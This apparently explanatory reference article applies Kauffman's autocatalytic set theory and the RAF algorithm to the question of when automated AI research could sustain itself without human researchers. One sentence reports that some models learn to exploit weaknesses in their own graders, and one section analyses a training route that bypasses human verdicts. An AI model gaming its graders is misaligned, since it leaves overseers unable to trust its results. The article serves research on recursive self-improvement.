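# When automated AI research becomes self-sustaining, and what autocatalytic set theory says about it

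## Self-sustaining chemistry and the loop of AI research

An autocatalytic set is a group of molecules that speed up one another's formation, so the group sustains itself on ingredients from its surroundings. The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed the idea in 1971 to explain how life could have begun. AI research and development (AI R&D) now resembles such a set in one respect, because AI companies use their current models to build the next ones. If models one day did all of the R&D, this loop would run without human researchers. Economists have studied the separate question of whether it would also keep speeding up.

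### Catalysts and sets that sustain themselves

A catalyst makes a chemical reaction go much faster without being used up. Living cells rely on catalysts for most of their reactions, and nearly all of these catalysts are enzymes, a class of proteins. Enzymes raise reaction rates by many orders of magnitude and also bring the rates of different reactions closer together. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* (Hordijk and Steel, 2018) compares several biological reactions whose rates range over roughly 15 orders of magnitude without enzymes and only three or four with them. The narrower range matters because a chain of reactions can make its end product only as fast as its slowest reaction allows.

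In autocatalysis, a reaction makes its own catalyst. For example, certain esters release an acid when they break down in water, and the acid speeds up the breakdown of the remaining ester, so the reaction accelerates until the ester runs low. Wilhelm Ostwald introduced the concept in 1890 after observing a reaction of this kind.

Kauffman extended autocatalysis from single molecules to sets of molecules. In *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth*, Kauffman (2011) recalls the smallest example, in which molecule A catalyses the formation of B from B's precursors and B catalyses the formation of A from A's precursors. The pair reproduces itself, although neither molecule catalyses its own formation. Most chemists then working on the origin of life were trying to get a strand of RNA to copy itself by lining up the building blocks of its partner strand. By the time he wrote, about four decades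 of attempts to do this without enzymes had failed. Kauffman wanted a route to reproduction that would work even if the laws of chemistry did not allow a double helix.

In 1971 nobody knew which molecules in a mixture catalyse which reactions, so Kauffman gave every molecule in his model the same fixed chance of catalysing any given reaction. As the variety of molecules grows, the number of possible reactions among them grows faster. Eventually so many reactions have a catalyst that the mixture almost certainly contains a self-sustaining set. Kauffman published a later version of the model in 1986. Mathematicians have since turned the idea into an exact test. A set of reactions passes if it can get all its ingredients and catalysts from its own products or from the food set, meaning the molecules that the environment supplies. A set that passes is called a RAF set, short for reflexively autocatalytic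 and food-generated.

Such sets exist in real chemistry. In 1986 Guenter von Kiedrowski reported a DNA strand of six letters that joined two three-letter fragments into a copy of itself, and in 1994 he and a colleague reported a pair of strands that each assembled the other. Later laboratory sets, which Hordijk and Steel review, contain nine peptides (short protein chains) or as many as 16 ribozymes (RNA molecules that act as catalysts). Almost the entire metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli* is also such a set.

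The test covers only what makes what. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out that Kauffman's definition of autocatalytic sets omits membranes, spatial layout, and how reactions that need energy get it from reactions that release it. Hordijk and Steel therefore treat autocatalytic sets as necessary but not sufficient for life-like behaviour.

### AI research as a chain of steps

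*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of staff from leading AI companies and outside experts. It divides the daily work of AI R&D between the two main jobs in the companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write code, monitor runs, fix bugs and build datasets and simulated environments. The work forms a chain in which someone has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, judges the result, and builds what worked into the training of a successor model. The successor then helps with the next round.

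The chemical vocabulary applies to this chain by analogy. Each step takes in ideas, code, data and computing time, and produces a result or an improved component. The catalyst is the person or system that does the work. A model that has written the code for one experiment can write the code for the next, but the computing time has been used up. Human researchers are also catalysts, but the loop does not produce them. Like chips and electricity, they come from outside, so they belong to the food set.

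AI already catalyses several links, most visibly coding. One machine-learning researcher told the workshop that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, though Toner and colleagues also mention a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. In judging, companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. In preparing the training of successors, an employee of one company used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. AI also contributes ideas. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use a language model to guide a search through possible programs, have found algorithms that developers can feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. By September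 2026, according to Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI agents were also beginning to propose experiments, analyse results and reproduce papers.

These catalysts vary widely in quality. Training on a model's own output works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that it degrades elsewhere, and that some models learn to exploit weaknesses in their own graders. If that persists, people may be needed to judge open-ended results for longer than they are needed for coding.

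The research loop has the collective form that interested Kauffman, because its models produce a successor together rather than each copying itself. A coding model builds practice environments, a second model filters the data, and a training run uses the environments and data to produce a successor that can replace both models. But a chemical set remakes the same kinds of molecule, while a laboratory wants each new model to be better than the last. A research loop could therefore supply itself with everything it needs and still not produce better models.

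### Four notions and Good's argument

Writers on the subject usually call the process recursive self-improvement, and they mean different things by it. For some, any technology that contributes to its own improvement qualifies; others reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated the process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set the phrase aside and define four narrower notions:

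- A feedback loop exists when what a system puts out today goes back in as an input tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time.
- R&D automatability holds when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost. Companies might still employ the humans, because adoption is slow or because regulation requires it.
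- Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems suffice to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.
- An intelligence explosion takes AI capabilities to infinity in a finite time.

The third notion requires the growth rate itself to rise. An AI system that became 10 per cent more efficient every year would improve greatly over a few decades, but its growth rate would be constant, so it would not be accelerating in this sense. The fourth is a property of equations. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so in practice the word can only describe growth that heads towards infinity until some limit stops it.

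The best-known argument in the field does not address these differences. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted at length in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Good's definition assumes a machine that can do the research, which covers most of automatability, and a feedback loop follows once somebody puts the machine to work. But the definition does not guarantee acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues object that acceleration may not occur if new ideas become harder to find, or if some link in the loop runs short of an input.

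Yampolskiy describes running a program that makes other programs faster on its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain is zero. The figures are only illustrative, but the example shows how a program can improve itself without help and then stop improving.

A defender of Good could reply that an ultraintelligent machine would also be better at solving hard problems. It surely would, so the argument depends on whether the ability to find improvements rises faster than the difficulty of finding them. In a later version of the argument, which Yampolskiy summarises, the philosopher David Chalmers states an assumption of this kind. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Good's passage implicitly assumes something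 like it, but only measurement can settle whether the assumption is true.

### Two thresholds

AI research has two distinct thresholds. It passes the closure threshold when no step needs a human any longer. In the analogy, every step would then still have a catalyst if human researchers were removed from the food set. It passes the growth threshold when a gain in AI capability, after one trip around the loop, contributes enough to further progress to more than offset the added difficulty of the next improvement.

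Closure is similar to what Cunningham and colleagues call automatability, except that closure does not depend on cost. A loop that ran without people at ten times the cost of a human laboratory would be closed, but it would not meet their definition of automatability.

Either threshold can come first. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program is closed with respect to rewriting, but it does not grow. The opposite could happen at a company that keeps 500 researchers and never hires another, if better models made them so much more productive that their discoveries outpaced the rising difficulty of the work. Progress would then accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, which is enough to meet the definition of Cunningham and colleagues, even though the work would stop if the researchers left. How long this could last depends on how well AI can substitute for people whose number is fixed.

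Burtsev's model allows for this possibility by including human researchers in the system whose growth he studies. He too finds a threshold for self-amplification, and it need not fall at any particular level of AI capability. He uses "operational closure" to mean the share of a potential gain that survives the development process. Despite the name, it can be high while people still do much of the work. Partial loops of this sort may already be running. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak forms of recursive improvement, with humans still involved, as "arguably already at play".

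### Earlier links between the two fields

The oldest link comes from John von Neumann, who began to ask in the late 1940s why machines seem able to build only simpler machines, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex ones. He proposed that there is a critical size of what he called complication. Automata below it can build only automata less complex than themselves, but those above it can build others at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become "explosive" if someone arranges it properly. His self-reproducing machine consists of a working body and a tape that carries its description. It assembles its offspring from a practically unlimited supply of loose parts, which play much the same role as a food set.

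Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, revive this idea under the name "complexity threshold" and apply it to language models. They propose that a model can keep improving itself unaided only if it can form and use an adequate description of its own workings, an ability they call introspection. They find only partial versions of this ability in current models. They prove that self-describing programs of the required kind can exist, but they call the extension to real language models a structural analogy and a hypothesis.

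Their requirement may matter less for AI R&D than for a single model working alone. Kauffman's sets reproduce even though no molecule in them carries a description of itself. An AI company already stores a complete description of each of its models, as weights and training code, and any other model with access could work on it.

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues brought the vocabulary of autocatalysis into AI in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). They designed a control program that starts from a small seed of human-written code, then adds and deletes its own components as it runs, keeping those that perform well. They describe such systems as autocatalytic sets because the components produce and maintain one another. The system cannot rewrite certain parts of itself, such as the management of its motivations. Their prototype learned to take part in live dialogue by observing people.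 Yampolskiy later credited them with formalising recursive self-improvement as autocatalytic sets, but they define such a set only in a short, informal footnote. Their set also consists only of the components of one running program and does not include a laboratory.

Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, apply the formal definition of a RAF set to the inside of a model to study what a conscious machine would require. Representations take the place of molecules, and operations such as analogy and deduction take the place of reactions. Vieira and Gabora find limited, task-bound autocatalytic organisation in today's systems, whereas *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood* (2024) states that current AIs are not autocatalytic. Neither finding bears directly on AI R&D, because a company's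 research loop could close even if no model in it had this internal organisation.

The nearest formal work on innovation is *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (Hordijk and Kauffman, 2022). It simulates an economy in which new goods arise by combining old ones and some goods, like tools, catalyze the production of others. The resulting networks are highly likely to contain RAF sets, so the test carries over from molecules to technologies, at least in a simple simulated economy.

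As of December 2026, no published work appears to have written out the steps of AI R&D as a network of this kind and run the RAF test on it. The growth threshold has a separate literature, including work by Cunningham and colleagues and by Burtsev, that does not draw on the chemistry. The closure threshold is this reference's own analogy, with research steps as reactions, workers as catalysts and outside supplies as food. Whether AI research meets it depends on how finely one divides the work into steps and how well a model must do a step to count as its catalyst.

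## How to test whether a network can sustain itself

The RAF test needs a list of reactions, a record of which molecules can catalyse which reactions, and a food set. It doesn't use rates, quantities or energies, so the same procedure works for the thousands of reactions in a bacterium and for an invented network small enough to check by hand. The test also works outside chemistry. In *Tractable Models of Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks*, Steel and Hordijk (2018) treat any process as a reaction if it combines items into new ones with help from similar items that remain available afterwards.

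### The two conditions

Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, describes a network by four sets, which together form a catalytic reaction system:

- X is the set of molecule types.
- R is the set of reactions. Each turns some molecule types, its reactants, into others, its products.
- C is the set of catalysis pairs. The pair (x, r) belongs to C if molecule type x can catalyse reaction r.
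- F is the food set, the members of X that the environment supplies.

The test also uses the closure of the food set, which is the food plus everything the reactions can make from it. The computation starts with the food, adds the products of every reaction whose reactants are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. This closure is a set of molecules and is separate from the closure threshold for AI research. The computation ignores catalysts, because a catalyst only speeds up a reaction that could also happen slowly without one.

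A non-empty set of reactions is a RAF set if it meets two conditions:

1. It is reflexively autocatalytic: for each of its reactions, the closure contains at least one catalyst.
2. It is food-generated: for each of its reactions, the closure contains all the reactants.

Both conditions use the closure under the set's own reactions, so a RAF set cannot rely on a reaction outside it for an ingredient. A catalyst may be food or one of the set's own products. Kim and Sönmez (2026) still use these two conditions in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?* and prove that in some random networks a few very active catalysts, or even one, are enough for a RAF set to emerge.

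A set can fail the second condition even if every reactant is either food or the product of some reaction in the set, as *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (Steel, Hordijk and Smith, 2012) shows. Suppose that making A takes some B, making B takes some C, and making C takes some A. Every ingredient has a producer, but the reactions can't start from food alone. *Algorithms for detecting and analysing autocatalytic sets* (Hordijk, Smith and Steel, 2015) calls a set a pseudo-RAF if all its ingredients and catalysts are either food or products of reactions in the set. RAF theory therefore treats a missing catalyst as delaying a reaction and a missing ingredient as preventing it.

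### Finding the largest self-sustaining set

A network of 50 reactions has more than a million billion subsets, far too many to check one at a time. The RAF algorithm avoids this by starting with everything and deleting what cannot belong:

1. Put all the reactions on a list.
2. Compute the closure of the food set under the reactions on the list.
3. Delete every reaction that has a reactant missing from the closure, or no catalyst in it.
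4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

To see why this works, take any RAF set M in the network. At the start, all of M is on the list. Extra reactions can only enlarge the closure, so the closure under the whole list contains everything that M could make alone. That includes every reactant M needs and a catalyst for each of its reactions, so the first pass deletes nothing from M, and by the same reasoning neither does any later pass. When the deletions stop, the surviving reactions meet both conditions, since otherwise the algorithm would have deleted more. If any reactions survive, they form a RAF set that contains every other RAF set in the network. This is the maxRAF, and there can be only one. If nothing survives, the network has no RAF set.

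The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Every pass except the last deletes at least one reaction, so the number of passes cannot much exceed the number of reactions, |R|. Each pass computes one closure, which takes at most about |R| sweeps through at most |R| reactions, and checking one reaction takes at most about |X| operations. Multiplying these gives Hordijk's worst-case bound, which is of order |X| × |R|³. Better bookkeeping lowers the bound to |R|² log |R|, according to Hordijk, Smith and Steel. The algorithm has handled random networks of several million reactions.

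The argument about M implies that new reactions, catalysts or food can enlarge the maxRAF but never shrink it, so automating one more step of AI research could not break a loop that was already closed. This guarantee fails if some molecules can inhibit reactions. Finding a RAF set then becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Hordijk, Smith and Steel show that the problem stays manageable when there are few inhibitors. A model that corrupted the data or grades that later steps rely on would be an inhibitor.

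The maxRAF often contains smaller RAF sets. An irreducible RAF contains no smaller one, so deleting any of its reactions leaves nothing that passes the test. To find one, delete a reaction from the maxRAF and run the algorithm again. If a smaller RAF remains, continue with that; if not, put the reaction back and try another. Once you have tried every remaining reaction, the set is irreducible. Trying the reactions in a different order can produce a different irreducible RAF, and the number of irreducible RAFs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Finding one is quick, but Steel and colleagues prove that finding the smallest RAF set is NP-hard.

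In a research loop, an irreducible RAF would be a way of doing AI R&D that could not sustain itself if any step were removed. Such sets need not be small. Hordijk and Kauffman sampled 100 of them from one simulated economy whose maxRAF had 1,101 production steps. Each contained between about 360 and 470 steps, and pairs shared about 80 per cent of their steps on average. Irreducible RAFs are minimal only by the RAF definition. Using a definition that tracks the amounts of molecules, Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, found up to 5,000 smaller self-amplifying cores inside a single irreducible RAF of about 50 reactions.

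### A research loop with five steps

The example below is this reference's own analogy. It reduces AI R&D to five steps, with computing power (c) and data (d) as food.

| Step | Inputs | Product | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | data d | idea i | model m |
| 2. Write code | idea i, compute c | code k | model m |
| 3. Run the experiment | code k, compute c | result e | model m |
| 4. Judge | result e | verdict v | human h |
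| 5. Train | verdict v, compute c, data d | model m | model m |

The model can do every step except the fourth, which requires a human. The example doesn't distinguish between a model and its successor because the test concerns kinds of things, not their quality.

In the first case, h belongs to the food set, as it would in a laboratory that can always hire people. Starting from c, d and h, the steps can make i, k, e, v and m. Every step has its inputs and a catalyst in the closure, so the algorithm deletes nothing, and all five steps form a RAF set.

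If h is removed from the food set, the closure still contains i, k, e, v and m, because computing it ignores catalysts. In the first pass, steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 have their catalyst m in the closure, but step 4 has none, so the algorithm deletes it. The second pass recomputes the closure with the remaining four steps, which lead from compute and data only as far as the result e. Without the verdict v, step 5 lacks an ingredient, so nothing makes m and the first three steps have no catalyst. The algorithm deletes all four, so the maxRAF is empty even though AI can do four of the five steps in this loop.

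If m learns to judge results, step 4 has a catalyst again, and the maxRAF grows from empty to all five steps.

*Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (Hordijk, Wills and Steel, 2013) describes a close chemical parallel. A RAF set is almost certain to exist if one molecule catalyses every reaction, but almost certain not to exist if that molecule catalyses all except the last reactions needed to make it and nothing else is a catalyst. Chains of reactions can fail in the same way. In an example from Hordijk, Smith and Steel, each molecule catalyses the reaction that makes the molecule before it, and only the final reaction lacks a catalyst. The algorithm deletes that reaction, then the one before it, and so on back to the first, however long the chain is.

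The share of steps that AI can do is a poor guide to closure, partly because it depends on how one divides the work. Splitting the coding step into ten smaller steps would raise the automated share from 4 in 5 to 13 in 14. The maxRAF would still be empty, because the new steps also need m, and m needs the verdict.

### A route around the human verdict

The five-step loop is fragile because it has only one way to make a model. Suppose the company adds a sixth step, which trains m directly from compute, data and the result e, with m as the catalyst. This step might represent training on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

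Without h, the first pass again deletes step 4. In the second pass, the closure lacks the verdict but still contains m, which step 6 can make, so the algorithm deletes only step 5, whose input is gone. The third pass deletes nothing, so steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 form the maxRAF. Losing the human judge now removes two of the six steps, and the loop still produces models.

*Self-generating autocatalytic networks* (Huson, Xavier and Steel, 2024) defines a network's core as the set of reactions whose individual removal leaves no RAF set. These are the steps that such a detour cannot replace. With h available, all five steps of the original loop belong to the core. After step 6 is added, only steps 1, 2 and 3 do. The paper proves that a network has a single irreducible RAF exactly when its core is itself a RAF set. The three core steps cannot make m, so they are not a RAF set, and the six-step network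 has two irreducible RAFs, one that includes the human verdict and one that bypasses it.

Larger networks can be robust but still vulnerable to some losses. Hordijk and Kauffman took a RAF set from one run of their simulated economy and removed its production steps one at a time. Most removals had little effect on the set's size, but a few reduced it to almost nothing. A count of the tasks that still need people is therefore a poor test of closure unless it also includes which of those tasks have a substitute.

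The second route is less plausible for work that a computer cannot grade, such as deciding which research direction deserves a large training run. The test would also accept step 6 even if the models it made were worse than those trained on human verdicts. Redundancy could therefore close the loop but slow or stop improvement.

### Steps that need several catalysts

In the original definition, a single molecule is enough to catalyse a reaction, but real reactions often need several molecules together. For example, the enzyme L-threonine dehydrogenase needs both a metal and NAD, a small helper molecule that carries electrons. Huson and colleagues report that 1,052 of 5,994 reactions in one metabolic data set involved combinations of two or more catalysts.

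An extended definition pairs each reaction with sets of catalysts instead of single ones. A reaction may have several alternative sets, and it passes if the closure contains every member of at least one. The rest of the algorithm stays the same and still runs in polynomial time. A reaction can also have the empty set as its catalyst, which means it goes fast enough without one. This answers the criticism that RAF theory requires a catalyst for every reaction, which is unrealistic for chemistry before enzymes.

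The extension matters for AI because models and people often work on the same step. If either m or h can judge a result alone, step 4 has two alternative catalysts, and the loop can continue without h. If the model does most of the analysis but a person has to approve the verdict, step 4 has a single catalyst set containing both m and h, and the whole loop fails without h, as before. Heavy use of AI in a task is therefore weak evidence that the task could continue without people.

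The extension also shows that merging tasks in a single chain need not change the result. If steps 3 and 4 become one task called evaluation, that task needs both m and h. The automated share falls to three of four steps, but the loop still closes with h and fails without it.

Huson and colleagues also propose a stricter test, in which no reaction may rely on food alone for its catalysts. They applied it to a large metabolic data set whose ordinary maxRAF has 1,357 reactions and found no set that passes. They consider this consistent with the essential role of metals, which organisms cannot make and must get from their surroundings.

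The original research loop fails the stricter test when h is in the food set, because step 4 relies on a human alone. The version in which m and h judge together would pass, because the loop produces one of the two catalysts, but that version also stops when the people leave. Removing h from the food set is therefore the more reliable way to detect dependence on humans.

### Where the first model comes from

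Once m can do all five steps, the loop passes the test without humans. Every step then needs m, which only the last step makes, but RAF sets allow this circular dependence. Hordijk explains that in a pair like Kauffman's A and B, one of the two reactions has to happen once without its catalyst, which may take a long time. After that, both reactions have their catalysts.

In a constructively autocatalytic and food-generated set, or CAF, every reaction must be catalysed, including the first. The reactions must have an order in which each one's reactants and a catalyst are already present, either as food or as products of earlier reactions. The automated five-step loop is not a CAF, because no step can go first. If people could do all five steps and belonged to the food set, the loop would be a CAF, since they could propose, code, run, judge and train in that order. This is roughly how the first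 models came about.

CAFs are too restrictive for most purposes. *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the chemistry Kauffman had in mind, a CAF would require short molecules to catalyse the making of longer ones, whereas he expected nearly finished proteins to be the catalysts. In random networks, CAFs also need far more catalysis than RAFs do. For AI research, requiring a CAF would by definition rule out any closed loop whose only worker is a model that the loop itself has to produce.

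According to Hordijk and Steel (2016), in *Autocatalytic Sets in Polymer Networks with Variable Catalysis Distributions*, the uncatalysed start is also why RAF theory separates catalysts from reactants. If m were a reactant in every step, no step could begin and the test would reject the loop.

In the analogy, the people who built the first capable model supplied this start. The parallel is imperfect because some chemical reactions happen unaided, while experimental code has to be written by somebody. A closer match is the "seed" that Peng, Linderoth and Baum (2022) describe in *The hierarchical organization of autocatalytic reaction networks*. They study systems that can maintain themselves on a flow of food but cannot start from food alone. Such a system needs some other chemical to be added briefly, and then continues without any more of it. Human work on the first model would be a seed,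 so it would not prevent closure. Human verdicts in every later round would prevent it, because they would be a continuing supply.

In step 5, the old model is a catalyst if a company trains each successor from scratch, because it does work but does not become part of the new model. If the company instead continues training from the old model's weights, those weights are an ingredient. Making m then requires m, which violates the food-generated condition, so the loop is only a pseudo-RAF. The algorithm would return an empty set, even though the loop could run indefinitely once somebody supplied the first weights. Adding the first model to the food set would fix this, but a food set does not record whether its members arrive once or continuously.

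### What counts as food

The food set marks the boundary between a system and its surroundings, so the choice of food set can change the result of the test. Kauffman's *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) describes the real economy as a generalised collectively autocatalytic set "fed" by renewable resources and human labour. If researchers likewise count as food, today's AI research could already qualify as self-sustaining. The closure threshold uses a narrower food set that excludes them. Two people who agree on every fact about a laboratory could therefore disagree about whether its research loop is closed, because only one of them counts a steady supply of human work as food.

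Studies of metabolism show how much can depend on this choice. *Autocatalytic sets in E. coli metabolism* (Sousa, Hordijk and colleagues, 2015) found that nearly all of *E. coli*'s metabolism forms a RAF set, with 1,787 of 1,826 reactions in the maxRAF. The food set of 438 members included ATP, which carries energy in cells, and a generic catalyst called "Protein" that stood in for every enzyme without a known helper molecule. The calculation therefore assumed that many of the enzymes a living cell has to build were already present.

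The network makes ATP, but Sousa and colleagues still had to count it as food because the reactions could not start without it. A living cell inherits ATP and working catalysts from its parent, so it does not face this problem. If a narrower food set gave a small maxRAF, that would show what the network could not build from that food alone, but it would not mean that the cells were dying.

Removing one food item at a time shows which inputs matter most. *Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism* (Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues, 2020) found that removing NAD from the food set cut the maxRAF by about half. Removing ATP made no difference, although ATP is an essential intermediate in the network. A similar test on a detailed map of AI R&D could remove different kinds of human work in turn. It should also test compute and data this way, because the five-step example only assumes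 they are food.

The maxRAF that remains after removing h measures how much research depends on people. If that maxRAF is empty, research cannot sustain itself without people, but it can continue for as long as they stay, and it may speed up as models improve at the other steps. The test does not account for time, so it cannot show how much research would speed up or how soon it would stop if people left.

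A chemical catalyst eventually breaks down, so a set that cannot replace its catalysts will die out, but model weights can be copied and so last indefinitely. If the human judge left the original five-step loop, the last model would still be available, which we could represent by adding m to the food set. The algorithm would then delete steps 4 and 5 and keep the first three. The laboratory could go on producing ideas, code and results, but it would never train another model. A non-empty maxRAF is therefore not enough for closure in AI research, because the maxRAF must also contain a step that produces the next model.

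## When closure appears suddenly and when it appears gradually

The RAF test gives a yes-or-no answer for one fixed network. Kauffman considered growing networks and expected self-sustaining sets to appear in them abruptly. Later work has shown that whether they do depends on the pattern of catalysis. The transition is different when many molecules each catalyse a few reactions than when a few molecules catalyse nearly everything.

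### The binary polymer model

Most of the evidence comes from the binary polymer model, a toy chemistry that Kauffman introduced in 1986. Its molecules are strings of 0s and 1s up to n digits long. A reaction either joins two strings, as in 00 + 111 → 00111, or cuts one string in two. Most studies count a joining and the matching cut as a single reversible reaction. The food set normally contains the six strings of one or two digits. In the uniform version, every molecule has the same small probability, p, of catalysing any given reaction.

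The network grows from 62 molecules and 196 reactions when n is 5 to 2,046 molecules and 16,388 reactions when n is 10. The level of catalysis, f, is the average number of reactions that a molecule catalyses. In the uniform version, f equals p times the number of reactions.

In this model, Kauffman's argument from growing variety means keeping p fixed while n grows. He expected the catalysed reactions to link up at some point into a giant component that sustains itself. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) repeats the argument and calls the change a "first-order phase transition", the physicist's term for an abrupt change such as boiling.

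The weakness is that a fixed p makes f grow exponentially too. If p is one in 10,000, a molecule catalyses 1.6 reactions on average when n is 10, but almost 3,800 when n is 20, which is unlikely for real molecules.

### How much catalysis is enough

Closure needs far less catalysis. *Random biochemical networks* (Mossel and Steel, 2004) shows that the amount required grows only in proportion to n.

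The reason lies in the number of catalysts per reaction. A large network has about n times as many reactions as molecules. If each molecule catalyses f = λn reactions, then each reaction has about λ catalysts on average, however large n is, and the chance that it has none is about e^−λ. A string of length s can be made by joining two shorter strings in s − 1 ways, one for each place to cut it, so the chance that all of these reactions lack a catalyst is about e^−λ(s−1). Longer strings are more numerous, but each is less likely to lack a catalysed route. Once λ exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, this chance falls faster with length than the number of strings grows, and the expected number of strings that the network cannot reach stays bounded. At λ = 3, the formula gives a probability above 97 per cent, for any n, that there is a RAF set that makes every molecule.

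Some catalysis is also necessary. Every RAF set must include at least one reaction that uses only food, and the number of such reactions is fixed. As λ approaches zero, it becomes unlikely that any of them has a catalyst.

The proof requires more than closure does, because a RAF set need not make every molecule. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (Smith, Steel and Hordijk, 2013) reports that half of simulated networks contain a RAF set when f is 1.29 at n = 10 and 1.48 at n = 20. At n = 20, each molecule then catalyses, on average, between one and two of about 38 million reactions. Hordijk and colleagues report in their work on biological specificity that one to two reactions per molecule are enough for n up to at least 50.

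Kauffman also predicted too large a giant component. In *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012) measured the maxRAF at the level of catalysis where half the networks have one. It contained about 15 per cent of all reactions in the smaller networks and about 6 per cent at n = 16.

### Why the first sets are large

The first self-sustaining sets to appear are large, although they cover only a fraction of the network. Steel and colleagues generated 1,000 uniform networks with n = 10 at each of several levels of catalysis, f. They found no RAF sets below f = 1.20. Just above it, 6 of the 1,000 networks had one, and these six sets averaged 1,222 reactions. The irreducible RAF sets extracted from them averaged 624. As f rose further, RAF sets became more common and their average size grew roughly linearly, while the irreducible sets stayed about the same size.

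They then proved that the same pattern holds for larger n. Suppose p is set so that a RAF set exists with a fixed probability below one, such as a half. As n grows, the chance that any RAF set has fewer than about 2^(n/3) reactions falls to zero. The smallest RAF set at the onset is therefore exponentially large in n. For n = 40, the chance of finding a RAF set with 1,000 reactions or fewer is below 1 per cent.

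The proof compares the number of possible sets of k reactions with the chance that every reaction in a given set is catalysed by a molecule in that set. Such a set involves at most 3k molecules plus the food, so each reaction has only a small chance, at most about 3kp, of being catalysed by one of them. But there are many possible sets, because each added reaction can be chosen in roughly (n + 2k)² ways. At the onset p is of the order of 1/2ⁿ, so for large k each extra reaction multiplies the expected number of fully catalysed sets by something like k³/2ⁿ. That factor stays far below one until k approaches 2^(n/3).

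Small loops of catalysis may well exist before then. For example, two strings might catalyse each other's formation, but most strings are long, and two reactions usually cannot build their ingredients from food. A self-sustaining set needs both catalysts for its reactions and ingredients built from food, which usually takes many reactions. In small networks with low levels of catalysis, however, Smith and colleagues found RAF sets of a single reaction, catalysed by its own reactant or product. The theorem implies that such sets become vanishingly rare at the onset as n grows.

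In a uniform network, then, the first RAF set to appear is already large, and the rest of the network joins it slowly. Hordijk and Steel prove that the entire set of reactions becomes a RAF set only when f reaches about 0.69n², which for n = 10 is more than fifty times the level at which half the networks contain a RAF set. The average has to be this high to leave none of the many reactions without a catalyst. The molecules join much sooner than the reactions. In the simulations by Smith and colleagues, the maxRAF soon made most of the molecules while using only a small share of the possible reactions.

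### Specialists and generalists

Hordijk and Steel compared the uniform model with an extreme alternative in which each molecule catalyses either every reaction or none. If each molecule still catalyses f = λn reactions on average, the expected number of universal catalysts in a large network is λ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−λ. This chance is 39 per cent for λ = 0.5, 63 per cent for λ = 1 and 86 per cent for λ = 2.

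The two patterns differ even when the average is the same. The figures below are for n = 10. Those in the last column come from applying the all-or-nothing formula to the exact numbers of molecules and reactions.

| Reactions catalysed per molecule (f) | Uniform networks with a RAF set | All-or-nothing networks with a RAF set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none found | 12% |
| 1.29 | about 50% | 15% |
| 2.00 | nearly all | 22% |

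Generalists can close a network at levels of catalysis where specialists almost never do, but at higher levels they do so less reliably than specialists. The uniform curve is steep, and Hordijk and Steel conjecture that it becomes a sharp step at f ≈ 0.02n in very large networks. The all-or-nothing curve stays smooth at any network size.

Within any one network, however, the generalist makes closure appear all at once. It is a universal catalyst, so once it exists, every reaction has a catalyst and the whole network is a RAF set. The network also contains small RAF sets, because the catalyst and the chain of fewer than n joinings that builds it already sustain themselves.

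Kauffman and Steel (2020), in *The expected number of viable autocatalytic sets in chemical reaction systems*, show how much apparent redundancy a generalist catalyst creates. Suppose 20 reactions each make a different product directly from food, and each product has an average 1 per cent chance of catalysing a given reaction. By their formulas, the chance of a RAF set is 18 per cent if each product catalyses either every reaction or none, and 18 to 22 per cent if each product catalyses each reaction independently with the same probability. But the expected number of RAF sets is about 100,000 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. This is because any group of reactions that includes the one making a universal catalyst is a RAF set. If there is only one such catalyst, all of these sets fail without it.

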